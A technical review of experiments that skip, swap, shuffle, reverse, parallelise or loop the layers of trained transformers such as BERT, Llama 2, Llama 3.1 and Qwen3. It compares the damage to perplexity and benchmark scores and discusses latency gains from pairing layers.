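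Results from any run that adjusts the weights belong in a separate column, because the model may have adapted to the new arrangement. The standard evaluation of BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, includes fine-tuning, so Sun and colleagues' main BERT results don't come from a frozen model. They also ran a version that trained only a new output layer. Readers can't correct for fine-tuning by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect varies. When Sun and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on science exam questions, the fine-tuning helped if they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers and hurt if they had skipped more.

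A modified model that has been fine-tuned also needs a baseline fine-tuned in the same way. Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, which raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 26.8, and then trained a small set of added weights on Wikipedia text, which lowered it to 19.0. That is better than the original model's 23.5, but the same training lowered the full model's perplexity to 17.3, so the training closed only about half of the gap between the two models.

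The result can also depend on how far the model has been trained. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at several points during the training of open models. Using the same texts each time, they measured how often skipping a layer changed the most likely next token. In Pythia-160M, the share of changed tokens rose from 29% to 37% between an early checkpoint and the end of training. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell slightly, from 14.6% to 13.1%. KL divergence and the rise in prediction error moved in the same direction as this share in both models, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more than the choice of measure.

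The order of the layers from least to most sensitive was more stable. Its median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. Tao and colleagues tested skipping layers, not reordering them, but their result suggests that a window of layers chosen on one checkpoint will often suit a later one, though the drop in performance has to be measured again.

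### Interchange and replacement

Garcia used KL divergence to define two distances between layers. The interchange distance is the average divergence caused by swapping the two layers. For the replacement distance, either layer can overwrite the other, which gives two modified models, and Garcia takes the larger of their average divergences. This makes replacement look worse than averaging the two directions would. Among neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the mean replacement distance was 1.13, compared with 0.75 if the two directions are averaged. The choice hardly changed the ranking of pairs.

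For GPT-2 Medium, Garcia measured replacement for all 276 pairs of layers, which took about 20 minutes on a CPU. The distance was below 0.05 for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036, and nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a distance above 2. Interchange gave similar values for the closest pairs in this model. The ranking is more reliable than the values, because Garcia also reports an average over both directions of 0.001 for layers 4 and 5. The two figures can't both be right, since the larger of two non-negative numbers is at most twice their average.

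In Qwen3-8B the two distances differed widely. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, and none had a replacement distance that low. Garcia then used each distance to choose which layers to remove, to test whether the difference matters for shrinking a model. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Representation similarity, a common alternative, compares the layers' internal activations, not the model's output.

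| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B, one removed | Qwen3-8B, three removed | Llama 3.1 8B, one removed | Llama 3.1 8B, three removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Representation similarity | 9.6% | 24.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, choosing which layers to remove by interchange did the least damage, while choosing them by representation similarity or replacement did worse than choosing at random. The 10.2% figure for removing three layers comes from a search confined to layers 15 to 21. Spreading the removals out raised the figure to 15.3%, which is still the lowest in its column.

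These choices don't match the distances that Garcia reports. The stated rule scores each layer by its smallest distance to any partner and removes the layer with the lowest score. Layers 25 and 26 were the closest pair by interchange distance, but layer 17 was removed. Layers 15 and 17 were the closest pair by replacement distance, but layer 32 was removed. Under the stated rule, replacement could also have picked layer 17, the layer that did so well for interchange. In a smaller rerun, replacement distance also predicted how much removing a layer hurts performance better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. So the table is good evidence that removing layer 17 hurts performance much less than removing layer 32, but weaker evidence that interchange is the better way to find such layers.

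A small interchange distance also doesn't mean that a layer can be removed without harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, swapping layers 25 and 26 changed the output by 0.001 nats, but removing layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%, equivalent to a 0.09 nat increase in loss. Garcia argues that layers that commute contribute independently. However, large interaction terms can also cancel in a swap, and a layer that contributes independently can still be important.

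The layers in Llama 3.1 8B, unlike those in Qwen3-8B, are already good substitutes for their neighbours. Of its 31 neighbouring pairs, 27 had a replacement distance below 0.05, and the closest had 0.005, compared with 0.171 in Qwen3-8B. Interchange distances were even smaller, averaging about 30% of the replacement distance. Both distances were so low across most of the stack that either could be used to choose a layer whose removal did fairly little damage. With three layers removed, choosing by either distance was only marginally better than choosing at random.

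Garcia leaves the deeper cause open. The amount of training alone doesn't explain it, since Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its layers are worse substitutes. Turning off Qwen3-8B's rotary position encoding, which it uses to track word order, did not remove the gap between the two distances. Garcia suggests that attention design or the ratio of width to depth may explain it. However, TinyLlama 1.1B shares attention components in the same ratio as Qwen3-8B and behaves like Llama 3.1 8B.

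Part of the difference may also come from the test set-up. Garcia used 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen3-8B. An earlier run on Qwen3-8B, with fewer and shorter prompts, gave a smallest interchange distance of 0.018, compared with 0.056 in the larger run. A threefold change couldn't account for the whole gap between 0.005 and 0.171, but it means distances from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

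## Shuffling and reversing the middle layers

Shuffling or reversing a window of layers is a much harder test of how much the layers depend on their training order than swapping two neighbours, because it changes the order of many pairs at once instead of just one. Neither shuffling nor reversing saves time, since every layer still runs and waits for the one before it. Researchers use them to find out which layers could run in some other arrangement.

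### How to run the tests

The five layers at the centre of Llama 2 7B, layers 14 to 18 of 32, normally run in order. In the reversed version, layer 13 passes its output to layer 18, then layers 17, 16, 15 and 14 run, and layer 14 passes its output to layer 19. In the shuffled version, the five layers run in a random order, such as 16, 14, 18, 15, 17, between layers 13 and 19. Each layer moves as a whole, with both of its sublayers and their normalisation, and no weights change.

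A window of layers can be reversed in only one way, so a single run is enough to measure how much reversal degrades the model's performance on a given text. Five layers have 120 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, so a shuffling test can only sample them. Recording how many pairs of layers each sampled order inverts may help explain part of the spread in the results.

It is easy to make an error in layer numbering when shuffling layers. Running the shuffling code with the original order catches this, since the output should match the unmodified model exactly. Another easy mistake is changing the order while the model is generating a text. Each layer stores the attention keys and values it computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so after the change it processes new tokens using keys and values computed from a different kind of input. Calvo González and colleagues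 drew a new order for every run, which works for perplexity because one run scores a whole passage, but a test that generates long answers should keep one order per answer.

### Gradual decline in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large

Sun and colleagues shuffled or reversed the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, using progressively wider windows around the centre. In both models, average benchmark performance fell gradually as the window widened. Shuffling and reversing both hurt performance less than skipping the same layers, and shuffling hurt it less than reversing. Of all the rearrangements they compared, only looped parallel did better than shuffling.

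The model did better with the middle layers out of order than with those layers skipped, so the displaced layers, as a group, still made useful updates even though they read inputs unlike those they received in training. A few of them could still have done harm in their new positions while the others more than made up for it.

The Llama 2 results are stronger evidence for this than the main BERT results, which include fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues tested two other models of about the same size as Llama 2 7B. Mistral 7B, which has a similar architecture, followed nearly the same curves. Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in order.

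Calvo González and colleagues reached a similar result by measuring perplexity and shuffling windows of layers anywhere in the stack. Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B, starting at layer 15, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1, while shuffling the early layers or the last two raised it much more. When they removed layers instead, perplexity started to rise sharply after only a few, which agrees with the benchmark results, where shuffling layers hurt performance less than skipping them.

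Their tolerant layers are mostly in the second half of the model, so a window widened from the centre reaches the fragile early layers before it covers all the tolerant later ones. Centred windows alone will therefore probably underestimate how many layers tolerate shuffling, and it helps to test windows placed later in the stack as well.

### Why shuffling did less damage than reversal

Sun and colleagues suggest that shuffling works better than reversal because reversal is the exact opposite of the trained order, so any random order agrees with training at least as well. Counting the pairs of layers that run out of their trained order gives the same result, since reversal inverts every pair.

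The explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one that fits the result. Reversal also moves layers further from their usual positions than a random order does. A layer that runs far too early reads a stream missing many of the updates it normally sees, and one that runs far too late reads a stream with many extra updates. That could degrade the output even if the order of particular pairs didn't matter. The table compares four new orders for a window of ten layers.

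| New order of ten layers | Pairs inverted, out of 45 | Average number of places a layer moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each layer swaps with its neighbour (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) | 5 | 1 |
| Random order, on average | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| First five layers trade places with the last five | 25 | 5 |
| Reversal | 45 | 5 |

Reversal maximizes both the average distance layers move and the number of pairs whose order is inverted, so comparing it with random orders can't show which one matters. Swapping the two halves of the window would be a better test, because it moves layers as far on average as reversal does but inverts only slightly more pairs than a typical shuffle.

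*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports a similar experiment on 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. The experimenters swapped blocks of one, two, four or eight consecutive layers, keeping the order inside each block. In a conventionally trained model, swapping single layers did little harm except at the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping two eight-layer blocks in the middle, which together make up 16 of the 24 layers, reduced it to chance. Both explanations predict this pattern, because swapping two neighbouring blocks of b layers reverses the order of b² pairs of layers and moves each of the swapped layers b places.

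The same experiments included a second kind of model that fits neither explanation. These *depth-grown* models start training with few layers. The trainers then repeatedly copy a block of four layers from the middle of the model, insert the copy and continue training. Swapping four-layer blocks in the finished models reduced performance relatively little. Reversing four consecutive layers reduced it far more, even though this changes the relative order of only 6 pairs of layers, while swapping two neighbouring blocks changes the order of 16 pairs and moves the layers further.

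The structure inside the blocks explains this. The third layer of each middle block drew directly on the updates of almost all earlier layers. Skipping a block's second layer disrupted later computation most, and the third layer was often the most affected. Swapping whole blocks keeps the second layer ahead of the third, but reversal doesn't. The damage was worst when the four reversed layers were the last two of one block and the first two of the next. The number of inverted pairs is a rough guide to the damage when the interaction terms are of similar size, but a model can have a few pairs whose order matters far more than the rest.

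The finding that shuffling does less harm than reversal comes mainly from Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, so it may not hold for every transformer. Layer order also matters in TabPFN-3, a transformer that predicts the class of a row in a table from labelled example rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order of its layers without retraining made its predictions worse on average.

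### BERT-base and how much fine-tuning restores

The most detailed shuffling results come from Zhao and colleagues (2021), who fine-tuned BERT-base, the 12-layer version of BERT, on part of MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model reached 80.14% accuracy on 983 held-out examples, where guessing scores 33%. They then changed the order of its layers and measured accuracy again without further training.

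Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered the score by about two points on average over the 11 possible swaps. That is about 20 of the 983 answers, so the loss is clearly small, but its exact size is uncertain. Across all 66 possible swaps of any two layers, swapping layers that were farther apart generally lowered the score more, as expected from the number of inverted pairs.

The trend reversed for the longest distances. Swapping layer 1 with layer 11 gave 62%, and swapping it with layer 12 gave 70%. Zhao and colleagues infer that the first and last layers of BERT are remarkably similar, perhaps because both are close to the input or output words. This inference rests on very little data, since only three of the 66 swaps cover a distance of ten or more, and 70% is still ten points below the original model.

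The shuffling test kept a random selection of layers in place and randomly permuted the others, with 100 versions for each number of fixed layers. The shuffled layers weren't chosen as a contiguous block and could include the first and last layers, so this was a harsher test than shuffling only the middle. Accuracy fell steadily as more layers moved, but the median version dropped to chance only when three or fewer of the 12 layers stayed fixed. Even then, many versions did much better than chance, so two random orders of the same layers can give very different results.

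Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each shuffled model on the same task for three more passes through the data. This took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with more than a million in BERT's original training, and recovered most of the accuracy lost after a single swap. When at least five layers had stayed fixed, some of the shuffled versions matched or exceeded 80.14%. With fewer fixed layers, the models still regained much of their lost accuracy.

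That is impressive, but there are three reasons to be careful with it:

- The 80.14% belongs to a model that didn't get the three extra passes. An unshuffled model with the same extra training might have scored higher, and that would have been the fairer comparison.
- The claim about matching the baseline is about the best of 100 versions on a small test set. The top scorer among many similar models usually owes part of its score to luck.
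- The training and the test used the same three-way classification task. A model can relearn that task without its layers regaining the rest of what they did.

It also isn't known how well this carries over to a model that generates text. Sun and colleagues didn't fine-tune their shuffled or reversed versions of Llama 2 and left that for future work.

### Swapping neighbours in many models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested much smaller changes on many more models. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured the effect on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's first choice for the next token is right.

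They compared each swap with a matching deletion, for example the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 with 1, 2, 4, 5. In both runs, layer 4 received layer 2's output instead of layer 3's, and the only difference was whether layer 3 ran afterwards. Swapping did less harm than deletion in the intermediate layers, so a layer that runs one place late still does useful work. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion for whole windows of layers.

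The range of 72% to 95% almost certainly excludes the first layer, because changing it was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, turning the raw token vector into the form that the other layers use. The residual stream also has a small norm at that point, which probably adds to the damage. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The number of final layers to leave out of the window therefore depends on the model family.

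They also looked at why swaps do so little damage, by comparing each layer's update in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B before and after a swap. Most swapped layers wrote nearly the same update in both positions, which is the simple case where interaction terms are small. But in part of the first half of these models, when a layer moved one place earlier, its MLP wrote an update closer to the usual update of the layer it displaced than to its own. The update depended on the layer's position, and the swap was harmless because the layer wrote roughly what its neighbour would have written there. This fits the proposal by Greff and colleagues that successive blocks refine a shared estimate.

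Swapping two layers gives similar results whether each writes the same update in any position or adjusts to its position, but running them in parallel gives different results. Layers whose updates don't depend on position lose little when they read the same input. Layers that adjust to their position would probably both do the first part of the work, and neither would do the second.

### Newer and larger models

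Nearly all tests that shuffle a wide window of layers use models from 2023 or earlier. The closest results for newer models come from swapping pairs of layers. Garcia swapped each of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model tolerated this well, with every swap changing the output by less than 0.10 nats of KL divergence. The result for the first two layers looks odd, because Lad and colleagues found that swapping the first layer ruined every model they tried, including two from the closely related Llama 3.2 family. Garcia's short prompts of 64 tokens may partly explain the difference, but that pair needs a rerun before anyone relies on the result.

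Qwen3-8B tolerated swaps less well. Of the 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart, 18 had a divergence below 0.10 when swapped, and these were concentrated in layers 15 to 30. Swapping neighbours did about half as much damage on average as overwriting one with a copy of the other, but swapping layers three places apart did almost as much damage as overwriting. A random shuffle of ten layers moves each layer 3.3 places on average, so shuffling a wide window may well hurt Qwen3-8B much more than its neighbour swaps suggest, and more than it hurts Llama 3.1 8B.

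Training also affects tolerance, and even a single swap isn't safe in every transformer. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. One was a *looped* model, which runs the same four layers six times in sequence and so has far fewer parameters. A single swap in its middle reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage and tracking the values of variables considerably more than the same swap in a conventional model, whose layers all differ. A version with four distinct layers at the start, four at the end and a four-layer loop in the middle tolerated swaps about as well as the conventional model.

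No published test appears to have shuffled or reversed a wide window of middle layers in a language model with more than 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but only by skipping layers. Performance fell in much the same way as in the 7B model when they skipped the same percentage of layers. Since shuffling did less damage than skipping in the 7B model, the larger versions may tolerate shuffling fairly well, but this is a guess.

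There also appears to be no such test on a trained *mixture-of-experts* model, in which the feed-forward sublayer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The nearest result is about choosing an order before training. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same set of attention, feed-forward, expert and Mamba blocks (Mamba is an alternative to attention). The order from the paper's own procedure had a loss about 1.8 standard deviations below the average of 21 random orders that obeyed a few basic rules. If the losses of random orders follow a normal distribution, about one in 28 would do as well, so this is moderate evidence that the order matters. But each model learned its weights in its own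 order, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the order changes after training.

Mixture-of-experts models may be less tolerant of reordering. The small-update argument depends on a small change in a layer's input causing only a small change in its update. But a router makes a discrete choice, so a slightly different stream can send a token to different experts and change the update abruptly. This may not matter much if those experts do similar work. A test would need only forward passes through an open model, shuffling a window of middle layers and recording both the KL divergence and the share of tokens that go to different experts.

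## Running a whole block of layers side by side and averaging the outputs

Shuffled or reversed layers still run one at a time, whereas averaged parallel runs them all at once. Sun and colleagues tried averaged parallel after finding that middle layers still contributed when they ran out of order. If a layer's position matters less than whether it runs, the layers might not need each other's output at all.

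### Results in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large

To run layers 14 to 18 of Llama 2 7B in parallel, the model passes layer 13's output x to all five layers. Each layer returns x plus its own update, and layer 19 takes the mean of the five outputs as input. Summing instead of averaging requires adding up the updates rather than the outputs, because the five outputs contain five copies of x.

As Sun and colleagues widened the window, performance fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Averaged parallel did better than skipping the same layers but worse than running them in reverse. They call it curious that reversal did better, and the result is surprising because reversal looks like the bigger change. It gives most layers a stream with some updates missing and others present too early, whereas in averaged parallel the stream only lacks recent updates.

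Running 15 of the model's 32 layers side by side reduces the number of sequential steps from 32 to 18. Sun and colleagues estimate that this should roughly halve the response time if there is enough memory to run the layers simultaneously, but they didn't measure it.

### Why averaging may lose to reversal

For a window of M layers, the mean of the outputs is

(1/M) × sum of (x + fᵢ(x)) = x + (1/M) × sum of fᵢ(x).

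When the block has many layers, averaging their outputs is much closer to skipping the block, which leaves its input unchanged, than to adding every layer's update in full. Averaging adds 20% of the sum of the updates for five layers and 7% for 15. If the 15 updates had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions, their mean would be about a quarter as long as one of them. Averaging keeps any part that all the updates share at the size it has in a single update, which may be why it still beats skipping.

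Reversal adds every update in full and gets only the interaction terms wrong. The small-update argument gives a rough idea of which error is larger. If all updates have one length, all interaction terms have another, and everything points in unrelated directions, then averaging a ten-layer window moves the stream further from its normal value than reversing it does, as long as an interaction term is shorter than about 42% of an update. For 20 layers the threshold is about 31%. Csordás and colleagues found that most pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B interact weakly, so middle layers probably meet this condition. The shrunken update is therefore a plausible reason that averaging does worse than reversal, though Sun and colleagues didn't test it.

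### Adding the updates in full

Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 17 to 27 of Llama 2 7B as one parallel block, adding the layers' updates in full rather than averaging them. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.3, or 0.41 nats per token, and the effective depth fell from 32 to 23, counting the block as ten layers. Running a much longer stretch in parallel pairs raised perplexity about as much and cut the depth to 19, so one big block is not the best way to gain speed.

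Neither team ran both the averaged and the summed version on the same windows, but both teams also shuffled layers, so each version can be compared with shuffling. The summed version did about as much damage as shuffling ten layers, which raised the loss by 0.38 nats. The averaged version did clearly more damage than shuffling, since it did worse even than reversing the layers. I would expect this pattern if averaging did damage mainly by shrinking the update. The comparison is indirect because one team measured perplexity on windows in the second half of the model and the other measured benchmark scores on centred windows.

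### Feeding the mean back into the window

Writing x₀ for the original input, each pass of looped parallel computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/M) × sum of fᵢ(xₖ).

Sun and colleagues first used three passes for every window. This worked substantially better than a single pass, except when the window had only one layer. In that case, a single pass is the original model, while three passes run the middle layer three times.

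They then tried every number of passes from 1 to 28 on Llama 2 7B, for windows of different widths. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the width, except for windows of 29 and 31 layers. Those windows include almost the whole model, so the fragile early layers probably spoil the result regardless of the number of passes. The limit of 28 passes is a less likely cause, because a best number of 28 for 29 layers would still look proportional.

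In BERT-Large, looped parallel sometimes scored higher than the unmodified model, both with the usual fine-tuning and when only a new output layer was trained.

The looped version can score higher than the full model in both cases, because BERT wasn't originally trained for these tasks and an output layer trained on the looped version can use whatever the extra passes change. The gains therefore don't show that looping improves BERT as a language model. In Llama 2 7B, repeating layers two or three times never beat the full model.

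In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters with up to 32 loops. More loops helped at first, but even in these models the gains eventually levelled off or reversed, or training became unstable.

### Does looping work by restoring the lost updates?

If the updates stayed the same from pass to pass, K passes would add K/M of their sum. Looping might then help simply by restoring the update size that averaging reduced.

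| Layers in the window | Share added by one pass | Share added by three passes | Passes needed for the full sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 5 |
| 15 | 7% | 20% | 15 |
| 27 | 4% | 11% | 27 |

This explains why the best number of passes grows with the width of the window. It also explains why three passes fail with one layer, since they add three times as much as they should.

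The total update added doesn't explain why three passes did better than shuffling overall. In a 15-layer window, three passes add only about a fifth of the combined updates, while shuffling adds all of them, so something else must matter, at least in wide windows. Some layers may need other layers' updates as input, which is why Sun and colleagues tried looping.

Alternatively, the full sum may be too large, because layers that read the same input can't make the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers. The best number of passes would then grow in proportion to the width but stay below it.

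To separate these explanations, an experimenter could run the window once in parallel, multiply the mean update by K, and compare the result with K looped passes. Multiplying by M, the number of layers in the window, is the same as summing the updates. If the two versions do equally well at every K, looping helps only by restoring the size of the update. If looping does better at the same K, the layers benefit from reading each other's updates. If the best multiplier is well below M, the full sum is too large. The test needs only forward passes through an open model.

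The algebra suggests that looping should do somewhat better than summing. With as many passes as layers, each layer responds to every layer's update, including its own, at a little under half strength. This is a compromise, since in the normal order each layer responds fully to earlier layers and not at all to later ones. The table gives the estimated error for a ten-layer window, in units of the squared length of one interaction term, again assuming all terms have equal length and unrelated directions.

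| Arrangement of ten layers | Steps | Share of combined updates added | Squared error from interaction terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged parallel | 1 | 10% | 45 |
| Averaged, three passes | 3 | 30% | 42 |
| Averaged, ten passes | 10 | 100% | 25 |
| Summed parallel | 1 | 100% | 45 |
| Three passes, each adding a third of the full sum | 3 | 100% | 26 |
| Random order | 10 | 100% | 45 |
| Reversal | 10 | 100% | 90 |

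The last column leaves out the error from missing updates, which is probably the larger error in the first two rows. The fifth row is the most relevant to speed, because three larger passes should do nearly as well as ten small ones if the updates are small enough for the estimate to hold. Each pass still runs all ten layers, so the time saved depends on having enough processors to run them at once.

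### Small groups of layers in Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma

Scotti and Carman's short 2024 paper, *Towards Parallelising Pre-Trained Transformers*, varied summing and looping together. They hoped to improve the models' answers rather than make the models faster. They reasoned that looping through parallel layers gives a model more depth and lets it combine its features in new orders, which might help it recall stored knowledge.

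The experiments tested 16 set-ups on Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with six benchmarks. The set-ups ran two or four layers at a time, summed or averaged the updates, and either looped through the group or didn't. They ran either whole layers in parallel, or the attention sublayers together first and the feed-forward sublayers together afterwards.

Mistral was the only model to beat its unmodified version on any benchmark, and it did so only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. On the other benchmarks it scored slightly below the original. Llama 3 and Gemma had larger drops in their scores. With so many combinations of set-up, model and benchmark, one gain is weak evidence that parallel layers improve recall. Fine-tuning recovered some of the losses in the few set-ups where Scotti and Carman tried it, but scores generally remained below the original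 models', and Mistral's gain on TruthfulQA shrank.

Summing the outputs instead of averaging them seemed to make little difference, while looping had a more noticeable effect. This counts against the idea that looping mainly restores lost update size. If size were decisive, averaging four layers, which shrinks their combined update to a quarter, should have done much worse than summing them.

The results may be compatible. Scotti and Carman don't mention leaving out any early or late layers, and if a model averages every group in the stack, all the updates shrink by the same factor. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so mostly the stream's direction matters. Shrinking every update equally changes that direction much less than shrinking the updates of one window while the layers around it write at full strength, as Sun and colleagues did. The size of the update could therefore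 matter in their experiment and hardly matter in Scotti and Carman's.

### Iterating towards the original result

Looped parallel doesn't converge to the original model's output, however many passes it makes. Each pass adds to the residual stream without distinguishing earlier layers from later ones. Other methods also run layers in parallel repeatedly, but they correct their estimates until they match the sequential result.

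The simplest method is *Picard iteration*, which *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Calvo González's) describes alongside several related methods. Picard iteration starts with a guess of the input to every layer. In each sweep, all layers run at once on their guessed inputs, and the new guess for each layer's input is the block's input x plus the updates of the layers before it. The sweeps repeat until the guesses stop changing. If every first guess is x, the first sweep gives exactly summed parallel. The second sweep restores the interaction terms to a first approximation.

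In the normal order, the toy window from the start of this report takes 10 to 18.12. The first sweep gives 17.00, the second 18.10 and the third 18.12. Looped parallel instead gives 17.83 after four passes, and a fifth pass would take it to 20.16.

Picard iteration always reaches the sequential result within as many sweeps as there are steps, but it saves time only if it needs far fewer. It treats each layer's output as changing one for one with its input, which is accurate when the update's Jacobian is small. The large Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, even in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that two sweeps may often be too few. Newton's method uses the full Jacobians and can need fewer sweeps, but the computation grows with the cube of the stream's width, which is prohibitive at thousands of dimensions. Gonzalez and colleagues name network layers as one use for these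 methods, but they tested them on a word problem from algebra, a recurrent network and a sampling task. Counting the sweeps that a frozen language model needs would be useful.

Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, applied a more elaborate solver to training. They divide the layers among several GPUs, and each GPU starts from a guess of the stream entering its layers. After all the GPUs have run, the solver measures how far each guess was from what the preceding layers produced. It then runs serially through a thinned stack, where each layer replaces two or four and has its update scaled up, and uses the result to correct the guesses.

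Stopping after a few rounds leaves some error, which biases the gradients. In a 128-layer BERT, training on four GPUs kept pace with serial training at first, then diverged and stalled. Jiang and colleagues therefore monitor how much each extra round reduces the mismatch, and return to serial computation when extra rounds stop helping. After this switch, the loss closely followed that of serial training. On three language-understanding tasks, the accuracy of the fine-tuned models differed from that of the serially trained models by at most 1.2%.

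The method helps mainly in very deep models. On small problems with two GPUs it could be slower than serial training, and the speedup grew with depth in tests of up to 1,024 layers. For the GPT-style model, the forward pass was computed serially and only the gradients were approximated, so the results don't show that a text generator can run its forward pass with this method. The thinned stack would probably also work badly with a frozen model, because copies of one layer are poor substitutes for its neighbours in Llama 2 7B.

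A repair that needs less computation works between one sublayer and the next. A sublayer begins by multiplying its normalised input by a matrix W. If the stream is x and the previous sublayer is still computing its update u, the product W(x + u) splits into Wx + Wu, and normalisation only rescales the total. *Accelerating LLM Decoding with In-DRAM Parallelism* (2026) describes a method that computes Wx early, inside the memory chips, and adds an approximation of Wu once u is ready. Running the sublayers in parallel and summing their outputs would leave out Wu, so this method gives up some of the parallelism to keep most of the interaction between sublayers.

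## Pairing consecutive layers to cut response time

Pairing has come closer to practical use than any other rearrangement of a trained model's layers. Two teams have implemented and timed it. Zou and colleagues ran groups of two or four layers in parallel in LLaMA models, a method they call CQIL (Concurrent Computation of Quasi-Independent Layers). Calvo González and colleagues paired layers in Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and call their method Layer Parallelism. Both methods shorten *latency*, the time a user waits for an answer, but lose some accuracy.

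### What each layer reads

Take two consecutive layers with attention sublayers A₁ and A₂ and feed-forward sublayers F₁ and F₂. Write u₁ = A₁(x) + F₁(x + A₁(x)) for the first layer's update. The normal result is

x + u₁ + A₂(x + **u₁**) + F₂(x + **u₁** + A₂(x + **u₁**)).

Pairing drops the three terms in bold:

x + u₁ + A₂(x) + F₂(x + A₂(x)).

Zou and colleagues noticed that the second layer can recover part of its missing input with little overhead. Both attention sublayers finish before either feed-forward sublayer starts, so the processor running the first layer can send its attention output to the processor running the second. They call this *bypassing*. The second feed-forward sublayer then takes both attention outputs as input.

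The working version of Layer Parallelism goes further by adding the two attention outputs together and giving the total to both feed-forward sublayers. The first layer's feed-forward sublayer therefore reads the second layer's attention output as well as its own layer's, which never happens in the original model. Calvo González and colleagues point out that this version doesn't match their own formula and call its success surprising. The table shows what each sublayer reads, where a is an attention output and m is a feed-forward output.

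| Sublayer | Normal order | Paired formula | CQIL with bypassing | Layer Parallelism as built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, layer 1 | x | x | x | x |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | x + a₁ | x + a₁ | x + a₁ | x + a₁ + a₂ |
| Attention, layer 2 | x + a₁ + m₁ | x | x | x |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | x + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ | x + a₂ | x + a₁ + a₂ | x + a₁ + a₂ |

Calvo González and colleagues describe their perplexity maps before they introduce the working version, so the maps probably follow the paired formula. The benchmark scores and timings come from the working version. The perplexities and the benchmark accuracies may therefore not be for exactly the same model.

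On LLaMA 7B with pairs, bypassing raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 62.6 to 63.2, against 65.0 for the original model, and reduced the time saved from 27.6% to 27.0%. It recovered about a quarter of the lost score, so most of the loss came from the input that bypassing can't restore. In a group of p layers where each layer sends its attention output to the next d layers, the method needs d(2p − d − 1)/2 transfers. A pair needs one transfer, while a group of four needs three if each layer sends only to its neighbour and six if it sends to every later layer in the group. In a test with groups of four, the six transfers raised the score from 60.9 to 61.5 and reduced the time saved by one percentage point. Zou and colleagues used d = 1 in most experiments and recommend choosing d according to the speed of the links between GPUs.

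### Why the second layer needs its own GPU

Pairing layers doesn't reduce computation, so if one layer already keeps a GPU fully busy, running two at once takes about as long as running them in sequence. Memory speed is often the tighter limit. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each has 14 GB of weights, and the GPU must read all of them for each new token, whatever order the layers run in. Calvo González and colleagues say that fusing two layers on a single GPU gives no noticeable speed-up for this reason. Pairing could help on a GPU with spare capacity. In their tests, Llama 3.2 3B didn't saturate the GPUs when generating a single token until the context reached 2,048 tokens.

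*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to compare the two standard ways to spread a model over several GPUs. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a consecutive run of layers. The GPUs can work on different requests at the same time, so the system handles more requests, but each request still passes through every layer in turn. *Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices of each layer over the GPUs, which all work on the same request. In the simulations, tensor parallelism gave lower latency and pipeline parallelism gave higher total output.

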